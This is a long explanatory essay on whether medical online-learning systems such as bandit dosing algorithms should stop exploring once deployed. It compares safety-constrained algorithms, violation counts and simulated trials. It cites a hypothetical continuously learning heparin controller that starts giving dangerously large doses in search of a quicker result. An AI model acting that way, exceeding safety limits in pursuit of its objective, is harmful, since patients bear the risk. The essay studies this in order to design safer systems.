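# Should online learning systems stop exploring after deployment in safety-critical settings?

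## What a deployed learning system can stop doing

An online learning system is a program that makes repeated decisions and updates how it makes them as outcomes come in. Search engines and news sites use these systems to choose what to show. In medicine, a system might choose a starting dose, a place in a triage queue or a reminder on a patient's phone. To find out which choice works best, the system has to try more than one, so some people get a choice that looked worse for them on the evidence so far. Engineers call this exploration. When the system chooses drugs for patients, it is fair to ask whether it should stop exploring once it is deployed.

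"Stop" can mean more than one thing here, and the difference shows up only in the details of how these systems work.

### One patient, one choice, one outcome

The standard model is the contextual bandit. The name comes from the slot machine, the one-armed bandit: a gambler in front of a row of them learns what a machine pays only by playing it. Bouneffouf and Rish (2019), in *A Survey on Practical Applications of Multi-Armed and Contextual Bandits*, give the example of warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose differs widely between people. Physicians start patients on 5 mg a day and adjust over a few weeks. A first dose that is too low can end in a stroke, and one that is too high in internal bleeding. A bandit system would go through four steps with each new patient:

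1. It receives facts about the patient, such as age, other illnesses and genetic markers. These are the context.
2. It chooses one dose from a list, following a rule called its policy.
3. It observes what happened under that dose. What another dose would have done for the same patient stays unknown.
4. It adds the patient, the dose and the outcome to its record and revises its estimates.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning systems that deal with people, divides such an algorithm into two components. The learning component (step 4) estimates how well each action works, and the decision component (step 2) uses those estimates to pick an action. An engineer can change either component without changing the other.

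A greedy system always chooses the permitted action that its current estimates rank highest. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses "greedy" in this sense, for an algorithm without explicit exploration. A system explores when it chooses a lower-ranked action in order to learn from it. A greedy system still learns from every dose it gives, so learning from a dose is not enough to make it exploration.

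A learning system can explore with or without randomness. An ε-greedy system usually takes the top-ranked action but takes a random one in a small share of cases. Upper-confidence-bound methods explore without randomness. They estimate a plausible range for each action's benefit and choose the action with the highest upper limit, which favours actions with little data. Thompson sampling, first proposed for clinical trials in 1933, picks each action with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far. If the data leave a 70 per cent probability that a reminder helps, the system sends it 70 per cent of the time and explores by withholding it the rest of the time.

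*Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling and colleagues, 1996) gives the classic reason to explore. Early bad luck can make the best action look worse than a mediocre one. A greedy system will then keep choosing the mediocre action and never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

### Updating is a separate switch

Updating means changing the model or policy in response to new outcomes, with or without exploration. A dental trial in Los Angeles explored and updated on different schedules. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, a phone app paired with a sensor toothbrush for people at risk of dental disease. Between September 2023 and July 2024, the trial enrolled 79 people for 70 days each. Twice a day, the algorithm, a smoothed variant of Thompson sampling, randomised whether each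 participant would get a prompt. Every Sunday morning, it re-estimated the effect of prompts using all participants' data.

Oralytics explored without updating on six days of every week. The team could have stopped updating altogether by cancelling the Sunday job, and still randomised the prompts. It could also have kept the Sunday job but stopped exploring, by sending a prompt whenever the estimates favoured one.

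A frozen system neither explores nor updates. Regulators often call such a system "locked". *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), written by US Food and Drug Administration staff, cites the usual definition, that a locked algorithm gives the same result whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use. The first condition excludes randomised exploration, and the second excludes updating.

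Periodic retraining is a middle option between freezing a system and updating it with every case. Burgon and colleagues call periodically retrained models adaptive. Developers revise them in distinct versions, typically because performance has dropped, the inputs have changed or a lot of new data has accumulated. Retraining therefore updates the model in batches, and those batches need not include any exploratory choices.

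The best-known recent argument against freezing is also about updating. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) criticise the "train-then-fix" paradigm, in which developers train a system, hold it fixed until it has visibly decayed, and then retrain it. They want any system that still receives a usable score of its own performance to keep learning for as long as it runs. Their minimal example of such a system is a small neural network whose learning rate never falls to zero. They don't say whether it ever tries a lower-ranked action, so someone could accept their whole argument and still ban exploration.

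A deployed system can also stop updating its policy but keep exploring, for example by choosing randomly between two approved doses at fixed odds. Behdin and colleagues report the safety argument for fixed policies, which is that testers can examine them exhaustively before release. That argument counts against updating, but much less against this kind of exploration, because testers can examine the odds as well.

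Some variety in the data arises without deliberate exploration. Patients differ, so a greedy system may give one dose to frail patients and another to robust ones, and it keeps observing outcomes for both doses. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) calls this natural exploration. Clinicians add more variety when they overrule the system. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) points out that when clinicians accept, change or ignore recommendations, they create a joint human–AI policy, and that this joint policy is what needs to be evaluated.

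Overrides are hard to interpret as evidence, however. Zhao says that in intensive care, the sickest patients get different treatment for reasons that their records only partly capture. If patients do badly after a clinician raises the dose, the higher dose may have harmed them, or the clinician may have raised it because they were already doing badly. Deliberate randomisation avoids this problem because the system chooses with known probabilities.

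Two settings, exploring and updating, give four configurations.

| Configuration | Tries lower-ranked actions in order to learn? | Revises itself from outcomes? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | No | No | A "locked" model in a medical device |
| Updating without exploring | No | Yes | A dosing program that re-estimates after every patient and always gives the top-ranked dose |
| Exploring and updating | Yes | Yes, while in use | Oralytics |
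| Exploring to collect data for a later revision | Yes | Only at a planned revision | A system that randomises for six months, after which its makers issue a new version |

The last configuration has its own literature. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) proposes a recommender that revises its policy only a few times, say two to five, and explores more freely in later rounds if the earlier ones cleared the safety threshold by a wide margin. A system can also move from one row of the table to another. In *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026), the learner explores during a training phase of fixed length, when poor choices do not count against it, and then deploys the resulting policy.

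A rule against exploring permits either a frozen system or a greedy one that keeps updating, while a rule against learning permits only the frozen one. The greedy system can drop a dose that starts to do badly, provided it is still giving that dose to someone.

### Three doses and a limit

A hypothetical clinic treats 1,000 patients a year with one drug at one of three doses. The chance of toxicity at the dose given must not exceed 0.20.

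| Dose | Chance of benefit | Chance of toxicity | Expected to benefit, per 1,000 | Expected toxic reactions, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.05 | 500 | 50 |
| Medium | 0.65 | 0.15 | 650 | 150 |
| High | 0.70 | 0.35 | 700 | 350 |

The medium dose is the best permitted one, but the system starts without any of the six probabilities and has to estimate them from patients. For simplicity, the probabilities are the same for everyone, so the system can ignore context. The limit applies to the choice of dose, not to each patient's outcome, so the clinic can give everyone the medium dose without breaching it, even though 150 patients a year would suffer toxicity.

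These figures are plausible. Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere (2019), in *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials*, treat early cancer trials as bandit problems. The trials they describe usually compare three to ten doses and aim for a toxicity probability between 0.2 and 0.35. For some newer drugs, the benefit levels off as the dose rises, for instance once the drug has saturated the molecules it acts on, which is why the high dose here adds so little. Their rule picks the dose whose toxicity is closest to a target, whereas the clinic sets a ceiling. Their rule would also choose the medium dose if the target were 0.20, but it would choose the high dose if the target were 0.30, so the choice of dose depends a good deal on who sets the target.

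Bandit systems are usually judged by regret, the total benefit lost compared with always taking the best permitted action. Over a year, the low dose helps 150 fewer patients than the medium dose. The high dose helps 50 more patients than the medium dose but causes 200 more toxic reactions. Regret cannot replace the safety limit because it measures only the benefit.

The example also shows that updating without exploration can leave a wrong estimate uncorrected. Suppose the system has tried the low and medium doses on ten patients each, and five benefited from the low dose. On the medium dose, the expected number is six or seven, but the chance that four or fewer benefit is a little under one in ten. If four benefit, the estimated benefit rates are 0.50 for the low dose and 0.40 for the medium dose, so a greedy system gives the low dose. It updates after every patient, and its estimate for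 the low dose becomes very precise. As long as that estimate stays above 0.40, nobody receives the medium dose again, so the system gets no data that could correct its estimate for that dose.

### The heparin infusion

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) listed unsafe exploration among the problems of autonomous learning systems. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) applied that list to hospitals. Its hypothetical example of unsafe exploration is a continuously learning machine that controls an infusion of heparin, a fast-acting blood thinner. The machine's goal is to bring a clotting test into the right range, and in looking for a quicker way to do so, it begins to give dangerously large single doses. Challen and colleagues ask how anyone would set limits against overdosing and define which changes of strategy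 are safe to explore, but they leave both questions open.

They did not think the danger was close. They filed it under long-term issues, which they called "merely theoretical" in medicine at the time. The table that includes the heparin machine also lists a medium-term harm that comes from too little fresh evidence. When a regulator withdraws a drug over safety concerns, a system trained on past records cannot adapt because it has no data on the alternative.

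Oralytics, a learning program that prompts people to brush their teeth, explored on real patients twice a day. A badly timed prompt is a mild harm, but a heparin overdose may be fatal. Zhao draws the line by reversibility, so a low-risk message can support cautious online learning, while a drug or device may need prior evidence and close oversight.

### The case for stopping

Someone who wants exploration switched off before a system doses or triages real patients can rest the case on five premises.

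1. **Exploring keeps breaching safety limits.** A system that does not know how toxic the high dose is finds out by giving it. If it never stops exploring, it may never quite stop giving it.
2. **Nobody can confine exploration to safe actions.** This is the heparin question answered in the negative. If the answer is wrong, breaches call for a fence around exploration and not for a ban.
3. **A trained system can do without exploration.** Either the training phase has already taught it enough, or the natural variety of patients supplies the rest. Bastani and colleagues prove that the variety does suffice under certain conditions, and they also show that a greedy system can fail where those conditions do not hold.
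4. **The trained system stays good.** Patients and practice would have to hold still, or change in ways that the system can follow without exploring. Gazi and colleagues cite a car-racing program that its makers trained wholly in simulation and then deployed as a fixed controller. It had a highly realistic simulator to train in and a task that hardly changed, and they expect systems that deal with people to lack both more often.
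5. **No reviewer would permit it anyway.** Zhao writes that most work of this kind in healthcare relies on past records because "unsafe exploration is unacceptable", and Bastani and colleagues grant that it may be unethical to give a patient anything but the estimated best treatment. If this premise held it would settle the practical question whatever became of the other four. As a universal claim it is already false: the institutional review board of the University of California, Los Angeles, approved the Oralytics protocol. Nor are drug doses off limits: phase I cancer trials, as Aziz and colleagues describe them, give patients different doses in order to find the right one. The harder question is whether reviewers would let a system go on doing so in routine care, once the trial is over.

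## When exploration keeps breaching safety limits

The first premise of the case for stopping is that a system that never stops exploring may never stop giving forbidden doses. Testing this requires deciding how to count violations, because researchers use several methods and the same algorithm can do well on one and badly on another.

### What to count

Let cₜ be the average harm that the dose chosen for patient t causes in similar patients, and let Cₜ be the harm that patient t actually suffers. A clinic can set its limit τ on either.

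- Limit on the decision: cₜ ≤ τ
- Limit on the outcome: P(Cₜ ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

In *Safety by Design*, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) argue for the second. The harm must stay within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small chance of failure that the clinic accepts in advance.

In the three-dose clinic, the realised cost is 1 if a toxic reaction occurs and 0 if not, so the expected cost is the chance of toxicity. For a yes-or-no harm like this one, the two kinds of limit are equivalent, because accepting a toxic reaction in at most a fifth of cases (δ = 0.20) restates the clinic's existing rule.

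When harm has degrees, as it does with a clotting test, limiting the average reading is different from limiting how often patients exceed the safety limit. Suppose two doses both produce an average reading at 80 per cent of the safety limit, and the readings follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 5 per cent of the limit, about one patient in 30,000 goes over. If it is 50 per cent, about one in three does, yet a limit on the average would treat both doses the same.

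Dragazis and Pacchiano designed an algorithm for drugs whose effects become less predictable as the dose rises. In their model the realised cost is g(α) · (c(X) + ξ), where α is the dose, g is a known curve that rises with the dose, c(X) depends on the patient and ξ is random noise. A larger dose multiplies the noise as well as the average. They permit a dose when

g(α) · (c(X) + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ

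Here κ is an upper bound on the scale of the noise. The square-root term is a safety margin, about 3κ when δ is 0.01. The system has to estimate c(X) from data, so it uses the highest harm that is plausible given the data. It also uses the highest plausible benefit, and this optimism makes it explore.

The two researchers tested their algorithm on synthetic data and NASA's records of ageing lithium-ion batteries, not on patients. In the battery data, the current stood for the dose, the voltage change for the benefit and the temperature for the harm. They compared their algorithm with one that limits only the expected harm. That algorithm exceeded the limit in 13 to 24 per cent of rounds, depending on where the limit was set, while theirs exceeded it in 0.02 per cent.

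Exploration probably explains little of the difference. Even if it knew each dose's average cost exactly, a system that limits expected cost would often choose the dose whose average equals the limit. Symmetric noise would then push about half of those rounds over the limit.

A second choice is whether the limit applies to each decision or to a running total. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, state their dose-finding problem with a limit θ on the average over all n patients:

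P((Y₁ + … + Yₙ)/n ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

where Yₜ is 1 if patient t has a toxic reaction and 0 otherwise. This sounds close to the clinic's rule, but it permits something very different. If the clinic gave 250 patients a year the high dose and 750 the medium dose, the average chance of toxicity would be exactly 0.20. About 662 people would benefit, compared with 650 if everyone got the medium dose. A system that maximised benefit under a limit on the average would therefore settle on this mix. It could know all six probabilities perfectly and never explore, and every year 250 people would still get a dose that the clinic's own rule forbids. Shen and colleagues recognise the problem and also bound the number of patients who get a dose above the limit.

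Totals differ in one more respect, which is whether safe decisions can pay for unsafe ones:

- Net total: Σ (cₜ − τ)
- Total excess: Σ max(cₜ − τ, 0)

Suppose the clinic's system gives 5 per cent of patients a random dose and the rest the medium dose. In a year, about 17 people get the high dose. The net total is about −48, which looks like a wide margin of safety because nearly a thousand patients on the medium and low doses offset the 17. The total excess is 2.5, meaning that those 17 people can expect 2.5 more toxic reactions between them than the limit allows.

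Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, object to offsetting for treatments that unfold over many steps. An earlier rule, conservative exploration, required only that a learning system keep up with a baseline policy on average across all the patients so far. Under that rule, a system can treat many patients by the baseline, build up credit, and then spend all of it on one person. Xu and colleagues instead give each patient a separate budget η:

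Σ max(V(sᵢ) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ), 0) ≤ η

V is the expected outcome of following the baseline from the patient's current state, and Q is the expected outcome of taking the chosen action once and then returning to the baseline. Each inferior step uses up some of the budget, and a good step later in the same patient's treatment doesn't restore it. The budget limits lost benefit compared with a baseline that improves as data come in, so a violation in this study is a shortfall in expected outcome, not necessarily an overdose.

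### How fast violations add up

The premise that exploration keeps breaching safety limits is a claim about how violations accumulate. Let N(T) be the expected number of decision violations among the first T patients, which in the clinic is the expected number who get the high dose. If N(T) grows in proportion to T, violations continue at the same average rate. If it grows like the square root or the logarithm of T, they become rarer but never stop. N(T) may also stop growing at some finite value, or stay at zero.

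Under the constant rule, each patient has a 5 per cent chance of getting a random dose, and a third of those random doses are high. One patient in 60 therefore gets a high dose this way, or about 17 a year, and the number is the same in the fiftieth year as in the first. About six of the 17 have a toxic reaction, compared with two or three if they had all been given the medium dose.

Now suppose exploration shrinks over time, with patient t getting a random dose with probability min(1, 50/t). The first 50 patients all get random doses, but the hundredth has a 50 per cent chance of getting one and the thousandth a 5 per cent chance. About 66 of the first thousand patients get the high dose, compared with fewer than two of patients 9,001 to 10,000. The total number of high doses still grows without limit, by about 38 for each tenfold increase in the number of patients.

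The table compares these two rules with three others. It assumes that the system gives the medium dose whenever it isn't exploring, which is a generous assumption for the early months.

| Growth of N(T) | Rule in the clinic | High doses, first 1,000 patients | High doses, tenth 1,000 | High doses, first 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to T | Explore with probability 0.05 | 17 | 17 | 167 |
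| Like √T | Explore with probability 1/√t | 21 | 3.4 | 66 |
| Like log T | Explore with probability min(1, 50/t) | 66 | 1.8 | 105 |
| Bounded | Explore on the first 200 patients only | 67 | 0 | 67 |
| Zero | Never give the high dose | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rule whose violations grow more slowly in the long run can still produce more of them in the early years. The constant rule exposes a quarter as many people as the logarithmic rule in the first year, and its running total stays lower until late in the sixth. The square-root rule's total stays below the logarithmic rule's for about the first 36,000 patients. A clinic that plans to replace its system after two years would have fewer violations with constant exploration than with the logarithmic or the bounded rule.

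With an ε-greedy system that uses a fixed ε, the number of breaches grows in proportion to T as long as the forbidden dose stays on its list. The same is true of any system that optimises only for benefit, but the breaches accumulate much faster. The high dose helps 70 per cent of patients and the medium dose 65 per cent, so an upper-confidence-bound system without a toxicity rule would learn to give the high dose to almost everyone. Switching off its exploration at that point would not stop the breaches.

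The square root of T appears often in this literature, usually as a bound on regret. Dragazis and Pacchiano prove such a bound, as do Xu and colleagues. A regret bound does not limit violations, because in the clinic an overdose even reduces regret.

*Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (2022) describes an algorithm whose violations grow like log T. It estimates a plausible range for each dose's toxicity and keeps the dose available as long as the bottom of the range is below the limit, even if the dose may be unsafe. Each time the system gives an unsafe dose, the range narrows around the true value, until the bottom rises above the limit and the algorithm drops the dose. This takes on the order of log(T)/Γ² uses, where Γ is the amount by which the dose's toxicity exceeds the limit. The number of uses grows with log T because the ranges must hold for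 more patients as T increases, so ruling out a dose takes slightly more evidence.

The square of Γ matters more in practice. The clinic's high dose exceeds the limit by 0.15. A dose with a toxicity of 0.25 would exceed it by only 0.05, and the system might need nine times as many patients to rule it out. The algorithm therefore stops trying very dangerous doses quickly but keeps trying slightly excessive ones for longer.

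The number of safety violations can stay bounded when a patient's response to one dose also provides evidence about the others. Shen and colleagues propose SEEDA (Safe Efficacy Exploration Dose Allocation), an algorithm that assumes all doses lie on one toxicity curve with a single unknown parameter. A reaction at a low dose shifts the estimate of the whole curve, so the system can rule out the highest dose without giving it repeatedly. They prove a bound on the expected number of patients given unsafe doses and describe it as constant, however many patients there are.

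That guarantee is hard to reconcile with their other main result, that regret grows only like log n. The bound on unsafe doses includes a term proportional to log(2K/δ), where K is the number of doses and δ the tolerated chance of error. To prove the regret result, they shrink δ in proportion to 1/n, which makes the bound on unsafe doses grow like log n too. If δ stays fixed, the ceiling on unsafe doses holds, but their bound on regret grows in proportion to n. Either way, the proof depends on the curve having the assumed shape.

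To keep decision violations at zero, a system has to start from an action known to be safe and expand its options carefully. Even without these precautions, permanent exploration implies a permanent rate of violation only when the system explores a fixed share of the time and never removes the unsafe dose from its list, so the premise is not true in general.

### Simulated patients

The evidence comparing these methods comes from simulation, because nobody would run a trial on people to measure how much each algorithm overdoses them.

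Shen and colleagues simulated trials of six doses with a toxicity limit of 0.35, repeating each trial 1,000 times. They give the trial size as 300 cohorts of three patients in one place and as 100 in another. In the first scenario, the chances of toxicity were 0.01, 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.60, so the two highest doses were unsafe. Benefit levelled off at 0.60 from the third dose. In a harder scenario, the top three doses were both unsafe and the most effective.

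They compared SEEDA with several other designs, including two that hospitals use. In the 3+3 design, doctors treat three patients at the lowest dose and move up if none has a serious reaction. If one does, they treat three more before deciding whether to move up. In the continual reassessment method, doctors re-estimate how toxicity rises with dose as results come in, and give the next patients the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target.

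| Design | Basis for the next dose | Patients above the limit, first scenario | Patients above the limit, harder scenario | Trials that ended by recommending an unsafe dose, first scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Benefit only | 45% | 68% | 3% |
| Thompson sampling | Benefit only | 46% | 89% | 8% |
| Continual reassessment | Toxicity closest to the target | 63% | 100% | 66% |
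| 3+3 | Reactions in the last three or six patients | 23% | 19% | 68% |
| SEEDA | Benefit, among doses that pass a toxicity test | 17% | 27% | 4% |

The most useful comparison is between UCB and SEEDA, which explore by the same upper-confidence-bound rule, except that SEEDA adds a list of doses that look safe enough. In the first scenario, the share of patients above the limit was 45 per cent with UCB and 17 per cent with SEEDA. UCB's rule did not favour the third and fourth doses over the top two, because all four worked equally well. It spread most of its patients almost evenly over the four, and more learning would not have changed that.

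The continual reassessment method had the worst safety violations in the study, even though it was greedy in this implementation and did not explore at all. It picks the dose with estimated toxicity nearest the target of 0.35, whether above or below. In the first scenario, 0.45 was nearer to the target than 0.20, so the method would have settled on an unsafe dose even with perfect estimates. In the harder scenario, the nearest dose had a toxicity of 0.40, but the method gave 99 per cent of patients a dose with a toxicity of 0.50, so its estimates must have stayed wrong as well.

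The last column concerns the dose that each trial recommended after exploration ended. UCB exposed nearly half of its simulated patients to unsafe doses but almost always recommended a safe one, because the researchers applied the toxicity limit at that final stage. The 3+3 design exposed fewer patients to unsafe doses but often recommended one. Its figure of 68 per cent looks too high for the design as hospitals run it. Judging by the numbers, this version seems to have recommended the dose at which the trial stopped, whereas the usual practice is to go back one level.

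SEEDA's own record varied with how toxic the unsafe doses were. Shen and colleagues also ran simulations that combined simulated toxicities with benefit curves fitted to two datasets they call real-world. The unsafe doses in these simulations had toxicities of 0.60 or more, and SEEDA gave them to 0.7 per cent of patients. The algorithm starts by trying every dose once, including the most toxic, and in a run of 300 patients, trying each of the two unsafe doses once accounts for the whole 0.7 per cent. That fits the theory, in which grossly unsafe doses are the easiest to rule out, although the algorithm still has to give each one to a patient first.

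Xu and colleagues simulated multi-step treatment. For sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection, they used a simulator that earlier researchers had built from intensive-care records. It has 750 patient states and 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. They simulated 50,000 patients, each with up to 20 decisions. Their algorithm follows an exploring policy until it has used half of the patient's budget, then follows the baseline for the rest of the treatment. On its own, this would confine exploration to the early stages of illness, so the algorithm records the state in which it stopped exploring and resumes when a later patient reaches that state.

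It stayed within the budget most of the time at every budget tested. Ordinary optimistic exploration violated the limit much more often, and so did the older rule that lets good results for some patients offset bad results for others.

A second simulation covered HIV treatment, with the system choosing among four combinations of two drugs every five days for 1,000 days. Caution lowered the best score little, if at all. The budgeted algorithm's best score was between 3.72 and 3.84 million, depending on the budget, compared with 3.82 million for an ε-greedy system that ignored the limit. A purely conservative learner, which satisfies the limit by definition, reached 3.75 million. But this learner began with 10,000 randomly collected samples, so much of the exploring had already happened, and its score does not show that exploration adds little.

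The mathematical guarantee for the sepsis algorithm depends on assumptions that are hard to reconcile with conditions in a hospital. It assumes that no single exploratory step can use more than half of the budget, which excludes the heparin overdose. It also assumes that a patient can move from any state to any other within a limited time, which, taken literally, includes moving from death to recovery.

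A third set of simulations measures what is lost by avoiding violations. Yuan (2026), in *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, trained a neural network to run simulated early cancer trials with four, six, eight or ten doses. After every three patients, the network lowers, keeps or raises the dose. During training, it earned a point for each trial that ended with the right dose and lost a point for each that ended with the wrong dose. In one version, it also lost 0.05 points for every serious toxic reaction. Yuan then tested the network on 5,000 new simulated trials.

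| | With toxicity penalty | Without penalty | Four standard designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated above the limit | 18–19% | 32–36% | 27–29% |
| Serious toxic reactions per trial | 6.5–7.0 | 9.1–9.8 | 8.2–8.4 |
| Trials that ended with the right answer | 56.1–56.8% | 59.5–60.5% | 58.8–59.6% |

Without the penalty, the network found the right answer in three or four more trials out of every hundred, but there were two or three more toxic reactions in every trial, or roughly 55 to 95 more for each additional right answer. The extra exposure did not protect later patients from toxicity either, since the version without the penalty recommended too high a dose in 19 to 23 per cent of trials, compared with 16 to 17 per cent with it. Its advantage must therefore have come from fewer trials that ended with too low a dose or with none.

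In these tests the network always took the action it rated highest, so random exploration caused none of the violations. But its training had rewarded it for trying higher doses when that helped identify the right one at the end, which is a planned form of exploration. A penalty also doesn't guarantee that the limit is respected, and almost a fifth of patients still got a dose above it. Some of these overdoses were unavoidable, because in a tenth of the scenarios every dose was unsafe, including the one given to the first patients. Yuan does not claim that the network beats the standard designs. Those designs have a separate rule against overdosing, which the network lacked, and the test trials came from the same family of invented toxicity curves as the training trials.

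### Violations that outlast exploration

Stopping exploration would eliminate only some of the violations in these studies. Dragazis and Pacchiano distinguish two sources of failure. The first, δ, is the chance that a permitted dose harms the patient. The second, δ′, is the chance that the system's estimates are wrong, so that it may mistake a forbidden dose for a permitted one.

Even if the clinic never explores and gives everyone the medium dose, 150 patients a year will have toxic reactions by chance. A hospital that installs a learning system therefore can't measure the harm from exploring by counting toxic reactions alone. It has to compare the total with the number the same patients would have had on the best permitted dose. For the clinic that explores with 5 per cent of its patients, that means about 152 reactions a year against 150, because the exploratory low doses prevent about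 half as many reactions as the exploratory high doses add.

Wrong estimates are more dangerous. Suppose the clinic tests the high dose, which has a true toxicity of 0.35, on ten patients before it decides. There is a 26 per cent chance that two or fewer have a reaction, which would make the dose appear to be within the limit. In that case, if the dose also looks the most effective, a greedy system starts giving it to everybody.

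In a system that updates, each new reaction raises the estimated toxicity, and the system will usually drop the dose within a few dozen patients. A frozen system keeps giving the dose to 1,000 people a year, sixty times as many as the system that permanently explores with 5 per cent of its patients.

Giving more patients the high dose at the outset makes this mistake less likely. If 67 patients receive it, about as many as in the first year of the shrinking schedule, the chance that the dose looks permitted falls from 26 per cent to about half a per cent.

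## Whether exploration can be confined to safe actions

A system that starts with no knowledge cannot keep its exploration safe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two actions has unlimited benefit and the other unlimited harm. The learner cannot tell them apart in advance, so it can only guess. For such a learner, the second premise of the case for stopping is true. But hospitals already know a good deal about their drugs, so whether the premise holds there depends on how much a system must know at the start and how far that knowledge extends.

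### Optimism about benefit, pessimism about harm

Most algorithms with a safety guarantee follow roughly the same routine:

1. Start from a safe fallback, an action or policy that people already know respects the limit.
2. Use the data so far to estimate a plausible range for the benefit and the harm of each option.
3. Permit an option only if the top of its harm range is within the limit.
4. Choose the permitted option with the highest plausible benefit.
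5. Record the outcome, narrow the ranges and repeat.

When an option has little data, the ranges for its benefit and harm are wide. It is attractive because its benefit could be high, but it stays off the list of permitted options because its harm could be high too. As data accumulate, the ranges narrow and the list grows. By contrast, the logarithmic algorithm in the previous section permitted a dose until the data ruled it out.

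*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) develops this routine for multi-step treatments. Its algorithm, OptPess-LP, chooses treatments for K patients in turn. Each patient needs H decisions, moves between S possible states and can receive any of A actions. Each step has a benefit and a cost, and the expected total cost per patient must not exceed a limit τ. The designers must supply a fallback policy whose expected total cost, c⁰, is strictly below τ. The difference, τ − c⁰, is called the slack.

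Before each patient, the algorithm counts how often it has taken each action in each state at each step. For a count of N, it computes a margin of error:

β = √(Z / max(N, 1)), where Z = log(16S²AHK/δ)

δ is the chance of failure that the designers accept. The algorithm adds (1 + HS)β to the average observed cost to get a pessimistic estimate of harm. The HS term accounts for uncertainty about which state the patient will move to next. The algorithm also adds a larger multiple of β to the average benefit, which makes that estimate optimistic enough for it to keep exploring.

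The algorithm then gives the patient the fallback if the fallback's pessimistic cost is at or above the midpoint between c⁰ and τ. Otherwise, it uses linear programming (the "LP" in its name) to find the policy with the highest optimistic benefit among those whose pessimistic cost is at most τ.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, none of the policies used for the K patients has an expected cost above τ. Their upper bound on regret grows as √K, apart from logarithmic factors, and is inversely proportional to the slack.

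They designed a second algorithm for cases where a safe policy exists but is unknown. Its total violation stays below a fixed limit no matter how many patients it treats, but this is a net total, so safe treatments can offset unsafe ones.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) later tightened the regret bound with DOPE+, an algorithm presented in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*. DOPE+ also needs a safe fallback and also guarantees, with high probability, no violation for any patient. Earlier algorithms used a worst-case estimate at every step of how a wrong forecast of the patient's next state would affect the total. DOPE+ instead uses a bound on how much those effects can vary over a whole episode, which allows a smaller margin.

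| Algorithm | Regret bound, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| OptPess-LP (2021) | H³ √(S³AK) / slack |
| DOPE (2022) | H³ √(S²AK) / slack |
| DOPE+ (2024) | H²·⁵ √(S²AK) / slack |
| Best possible for any algorithm, even with no safety limit | H¹·⁵ √(SAK) |

For a problem the size of the previous section's sepsis simulator (750 states and 20 decisions per patient), the DOPE+ expression is about 120 times smaller than the one for OptPess-LP. But the omitted constants are very large. The DOPE+ safety margin includes the term 10⁴H²S², divided by the number of times the system has tried a given action in a given state. At the simulator's size, this term exceeds two trillion before the division. Taken literally, the formula would not permit any policy until the system had seen trillions of patients.

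### What zero violation permits

OptPess-LP has a similar problem even in the three-dose clinic, where each patient needs one decision and there is only one state. Suppose the clinic plans for 20,000 patients, accepts δ = 0.05 and uses the low dose, with its known toxicity of 0.05, as the fallback. The algorithm can't try another dose until its margin shrinks to 0.075, half the gap between the low dose's toxicity and the limit of 0.20. That takes about 12,000 patients, or twelve years, and in that time about 1,800 fewer patients benefit than if everyone had received the medium dose.

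An engineer would use tighter constants than the proof does. A one-step treatment doesn't need the part of the margin that covers movement between states, and dropping that part reduces the wait to about 3,000 patients.

A harder problem is that the guarantee applies to a policy's expected harm, and a policy can choose actions at random. When the clinic's algorithm finally departs from the fallback, it gives an untested dose to just under 1 per cent of patients. It has no data on the medium or high dose, so it is equally likely to pick either. The policy's expected toxicity stays far below 0.20 whichever it picks.

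If the algorithm learned all the probabilities, it would settle on the mix from the previous section, which gives a quarter of patients the forbidden high dose. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, this is zero violation. To enforce the clinic's own rule, the engineer has to apply the pessimistic test to each dose separately.

### The first patients on an untested dose

Suppose the clinic permits a dose only when a one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on its toxicity is no higher than 0.20. The medium dose has a true toxicity of 0.15. If the observed rate in n patients matches it, the upper bound is approximately

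0.15 + 1.645 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / n)

This falls to 0.20 when n reaches 138. The clinic would therefore have to give the medium dose to about 138 patients to show that it may give that dose at all. About 21 of them would have a toxic reaction, compared with seven if they had all received the low dose.

A trial of 138 patients would have only about an even chance of success, because the observed rate is about as likely to come out above 0.15 as below it. For an 80% chance, the clinic would need well over 300 patients. The calculation also assumes that the clinic looks at the data only once. A system that checks after every patient needs a wider margin, because it has more opportunities to be misled by a lucky run.

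The number of patients needed to show that a dose is below the toxicity limit depends heavily on how far below it is. For the low dose, 14 patients would be enough if none had a reaction. A dose with a toxicity of 0.19 would need about 4,200 patients.

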